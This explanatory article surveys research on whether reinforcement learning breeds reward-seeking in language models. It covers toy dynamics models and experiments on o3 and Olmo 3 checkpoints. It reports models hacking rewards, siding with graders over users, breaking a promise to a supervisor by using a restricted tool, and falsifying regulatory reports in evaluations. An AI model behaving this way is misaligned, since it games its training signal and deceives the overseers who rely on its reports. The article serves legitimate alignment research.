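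In Geodesic's simulations, models that started with different mixtures of the two successful patterns had indistinguishable training curves. Only the model that started with more of the aligned pattern behaved well outside training. This is a reason to pay attention to a model's habits before reinforcement learning begins, because the reward can't correct a bad motive that produces good work.

A bad habit is harder to keep out when it earns more reward than good behaviour. In another version, honest attempts succeed 80 per cent of the time and a hack always works. If honest attempts and the hack start out equally likely, the model learns to hack. If the hack starts out much rarer, the model first learns to do the task honestly, but switches to the hack with enough further training. Chance also matters, because real training uses a limited number of attempts at each step. A habit with a share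 of 0.1 per cent would appear in about one in 60 groups of 16 attempts. In the simulations with small groups, even some starting points that had looked safe led to hacking when a run happened to sample the hack early.

Geodesic stresses that these results do not prove that language models behave the same way. The effects depend on how the toy model represents its probabilities, and the toy model has only one task.

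These dynamics suggest one explanation for why inviting Claude to cheat, in an Anthropic experiment, stopped it from becoming destructive in other ways. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes such methods as giving high-reward behaviour a decoy motive. If the model cheats because the instructions invite it to, training reinforces obedience instead of a more harmful motive. But training might still reinforce reward-seeking, and only teach the model to show it in environments with that sort of instruction. Puria thinks researchers can't yet tell in advance which will happen.

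### Two branches and many environments

The models so far treat success rates as fixed, although training is meant to raise them. *Physics of RL* lets them change. On each attempt in an environment, the model takes one of two branches, either reasoning about reward or relying on ordinary, local skill. The skill gap is the difference between the two branches' success rates. Each branch improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, at a speed called its learnability, and both can eventually reach perfect performance. Transfer is how much a change in the habit of reward-seeking, or in a skill, carries over from one environment to others.

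With a single environment, reward-seeking can win in two ways. It may start with a higher success rate and take over before the local skill catches up. Or it may start with no advantage but improve so quickly that it soon has one.

A minimal version with N identical environments shows where variety comes in. Let x be the success rate with reward-seeking and y the rate without it. Suppose that the habit of reward-seeking transfers completely between environments, that neither skill transfers at all, and that both skills have learnability c. Using replicator dynamics for the habit,

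$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p}=N(x-y),\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{x}{1-x}=c\,p,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{y}{1-y}=c\,(1-p)$$

This example keeps the earlier values of p (0.1 per cent), x (60 per cent) and y (50 per cent) and sets c to 0.01. In a single environment, nearly all the practice goes to the local skill, which catches up with reward-seeking after about 40 units of time. By then reward-seeking has grown to only about 0.75 per cent of attempts, and it declines afterwards. With two environments, it peaks at about 6 per cent. With three, it passes half of attempts while it still has an advantage, so it then gets most of the practice, its advantage grows and it takes over.

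*Physics of RL* calls the number of environments at which this happens the critical diversity. The effect depends on the habit transferring better than the local skills. If everything transferred completely, adding environments to the minimal version would speed up all three equations equally and leave the outcome unchanged. In the minimal version, each added environment also adds training. If the same total training were instead divided among the N environments, all three equations would slow down by a factor of N. The critical diversity would stay the same, but a short run might end before reward-seeking took over.

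The critical diversity is also extremely sensitive to the update rule. The table changes only the rule for the habit and leaves everything else as it was:

| Starting share of reward-seeking | Environments needed, replicator dynamics | Environments needed, plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3 | About 500 |
| One in a million | 7 | About 500,000 |
| One in a billion | 10 | About 500 million |

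In the right-hand column, the critical diversity is inversely proportional to the starting share, so it plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. *Physics of RL* reports a boundary of roughly that shape. In the middle column, the critical diversity grows only logarithmically as the starting share shrinks, so the line would bend. Either way, the model adds a condition to the verbal argument. Training must be varied enough, and the rarer the habit is at the start, the more variety is needed.

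The post also simulates environments that differ from one another. Each is a point in an abstract space, and the closer two points are, the more of what is learned in one environment transfers to the other. Learning speeds and starting skills vary at random. Reward-seeking still became more likely with more environments, as long as it gave an advantage on average and transferred no worse than the local skills. This held for three ways of scattering the points, one of them in 100 dimensions.

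### What the two branches leave out

The post lists several of its assumptions as unrealistic. It assumes that transfers from different environments add together, that every attempt either is reward-seeking or isn't, and that a single number describes how inclined the model is towards reward-seeking. It also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the reward-seeking branch at all, although a model that wants to please a grader would surely use whatever skills it had. Correcting this last assumption would make reward-seeking more likely, because the local skill would help both branches and the branch that ignores reward could no longer catch up so easily.

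One reader wanted the model to include a penalty for learning each skill. A general habit that can replace many separate skills should then win even from a very low starting level, because learning it incurs a smaller total penalty. If the habit only helps in combination with the local skill, improving that skill further may work better. Another reader agreed that a general habit would have more chances to improve, but thought that context-specific motives might make the best strategies easier to find.

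The same discussion produced the example of arithmetic, which transfers well between environments and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. The equations don't refer to graders, so they apply to any general pattern that raises success rates. The post also makes this point, and gives the pursuit of power as a means to other ends as another candidate. Applying the model to reward-seeking in particular requires evidence that thinking about the grader raises success rates and transfers between environments.

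The model also doesn't predict harm. One reader imagined a health system, rewarded for its user's heart rate, sleep and steps, that might seize control of its reward signal, force the user to exercise for ever, or give helpful advice. The author replied that even helpful advice is consistent with reward-seeking, and that the model distinguishes only between agents that reason about how they are graded and agents that don't. It doesn't cover how a reward-seeker behaves when nobody is grading it.

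The author thinks testing the assumptions on existing large training runs would be hopeless because nobody could isolate them there. Instead, the author proposes building small models in which researchers can set the skill gap and the starting share, training them first on single environments and then on several, and checking whether the measured transfers predict the result.

### Splitting a change into parts

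Biologists have a standard way to separate the reasons why a trait becomes more common, called the Price equation. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* gives it as

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}$$

For a language model, z could be 1 for attempts that show the trait and 0 for the rest, and w could be the success rate. Bars mark averages. The first term, selection, is the part of the change that occurs because successful attempts show the trait more often. The second term, transmission, is the part that occurs because what the model learns from an attempt differs from what the attempt contained.

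In the example of imitating successful attempts, selection raises the habit's share from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent in the first round. Now suppose that imitation is imperfect, and that learning from successes without the habit also makes the habit 0.1 percentage points more common, because the network uses some of the same parameters for both. Transmission then adds five times as much as selection. A rare trait may therefore spread mainly as a side effect of something else that training reinforces, in which case we would learn little about its spread by comparing success rates. The equation holds for any change, so finding out whether this happens requires measuring the two terms.

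Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, has a similar purpose. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and reinforcement-learning pipelines. They want measurements to replace the qualitative arguments that dominate the subject, so that developers can find and change the particular pressure behind a bad trait.

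### The experiment on o3

The main evidence from a large model comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which studied several intermediate checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Some checkpoints openly took their graders into account. When a user asked one of them for a random odd number and stray text suggested that a grader rewarded even ones, it answered "4".

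Stray text is a poor general test because a capable model may treat it as a trick and try to satisfy the real evaluator. The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs about what graders reward by training it further on synthetic articles, memos and textbook pages on the subject. The documents never described how AI models behave, so they gave the model no behaviour to imitate.

Changing one belief was not enough in early trials, for which the team had trained models to please a known authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. The models' behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

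The final design therefore sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and a second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of programs with double quotation marks, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader wants double, users single})-\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader wants single, users double})$$

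where logit R is the log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)). A model that ignores both authorities scores zero, and one that sides with the grader gets a positive score. Each copy trained on about 9,000 documents. The team repeated this for two other matters of coding style, with OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law also taking the place of users, and averaged the results over 14 coding evaluations.

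The later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. If the later checkpoints had merely learned the documents better, every gap should have widened, so this result is evidence against that explanation.

The researchers then tried something more important than quotation marks. In one evaluation, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't complete its task without it. The table shows how often two of the checkpoints broke the promise:

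| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In each case the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any of them. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, perhaps because so much text about honesty made promises more salient. This drop complicates the comparison between the two rows, but it can hardly explain a gap of 78 percentage points at the late checkpoint. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a second evaluation, in which a model faces penalties unless it falsifies regulatory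 reports.

The method also worked on models whose motives the researchers knew, though less well on some tasks. On short Python problems, it correctly identified whether a model had learned to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. But a reader of the researchers' post pointed out that on three of four broader coding evaluations, the model trained to please users showed almost no preference for them over the grader. The original model already favoured the grader by 33 percentage points, and a version that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards favoured it by 86.

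The two o3 checkpoints differed more in how far their behaviour depended on their beliefs than in how often they reasoned explicitly about the grader. On evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, both mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts.

Højmark and colleagues note that Anthropic has found related signs in its own models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. A model can be aware of a grader without obeying it, and when Anthropic suppressed that awareness in a more recent model, the effects were mostly on style and presentation.

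The o3 results support the claim that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. They do not test the prediction in *Physics of RL* that more varied training favours reward-seeking, because the checkpoints differ in amount of training and nobody trained a comparison model on fewer kinds of task. They also don't show whether reward-seeking spread because it was more successful, because it transferred better, or as a side effect of something else.

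### Olmo 3

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3 during a course on AI safety research, but it did not appear. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is training on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. vigji used broadly the same method, with synthetic documents that set the grader against another authority.

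The two experiments differed in several ways, any of which could change the starting share, the skill gap or the transfer between environments. The o3 checkpoints came from within one run by a leading developer, before any safety training. Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation before its reinforcement learning began, and these may have left it with different habits. The tasks and the amount of training also differed. In addition, one student project is more likely to miss a real effect than a study by a large team using a method it had developed and tested on known cases.

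Reinforcement learning did change how Olmo 3 reasons about being tested. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that the model said more often during supervised fine-tuning that it may be undergoing an evaluation. The rate collapsed during direct preference optimisation and rose again during reinforcement learning. In the 32-billion-parameter version, about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled the rate. This is compatible with vigji's result, because a model can notice a test without caring what the grader wants.

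In the toy models, the same process can also produce both results at different stages. In the replicator example, reward-seeking starts at 0.1 per cent and reaches only 2 per cent after 30 units of time, which a small experiment could easily miss. After 60 units it reaches 29 per cent. If this explains the two results, the effect should appear in Olmo after more reinforcement learning. vigji has published the code, the synthetic documents and every output, which other researchers could use to test this.
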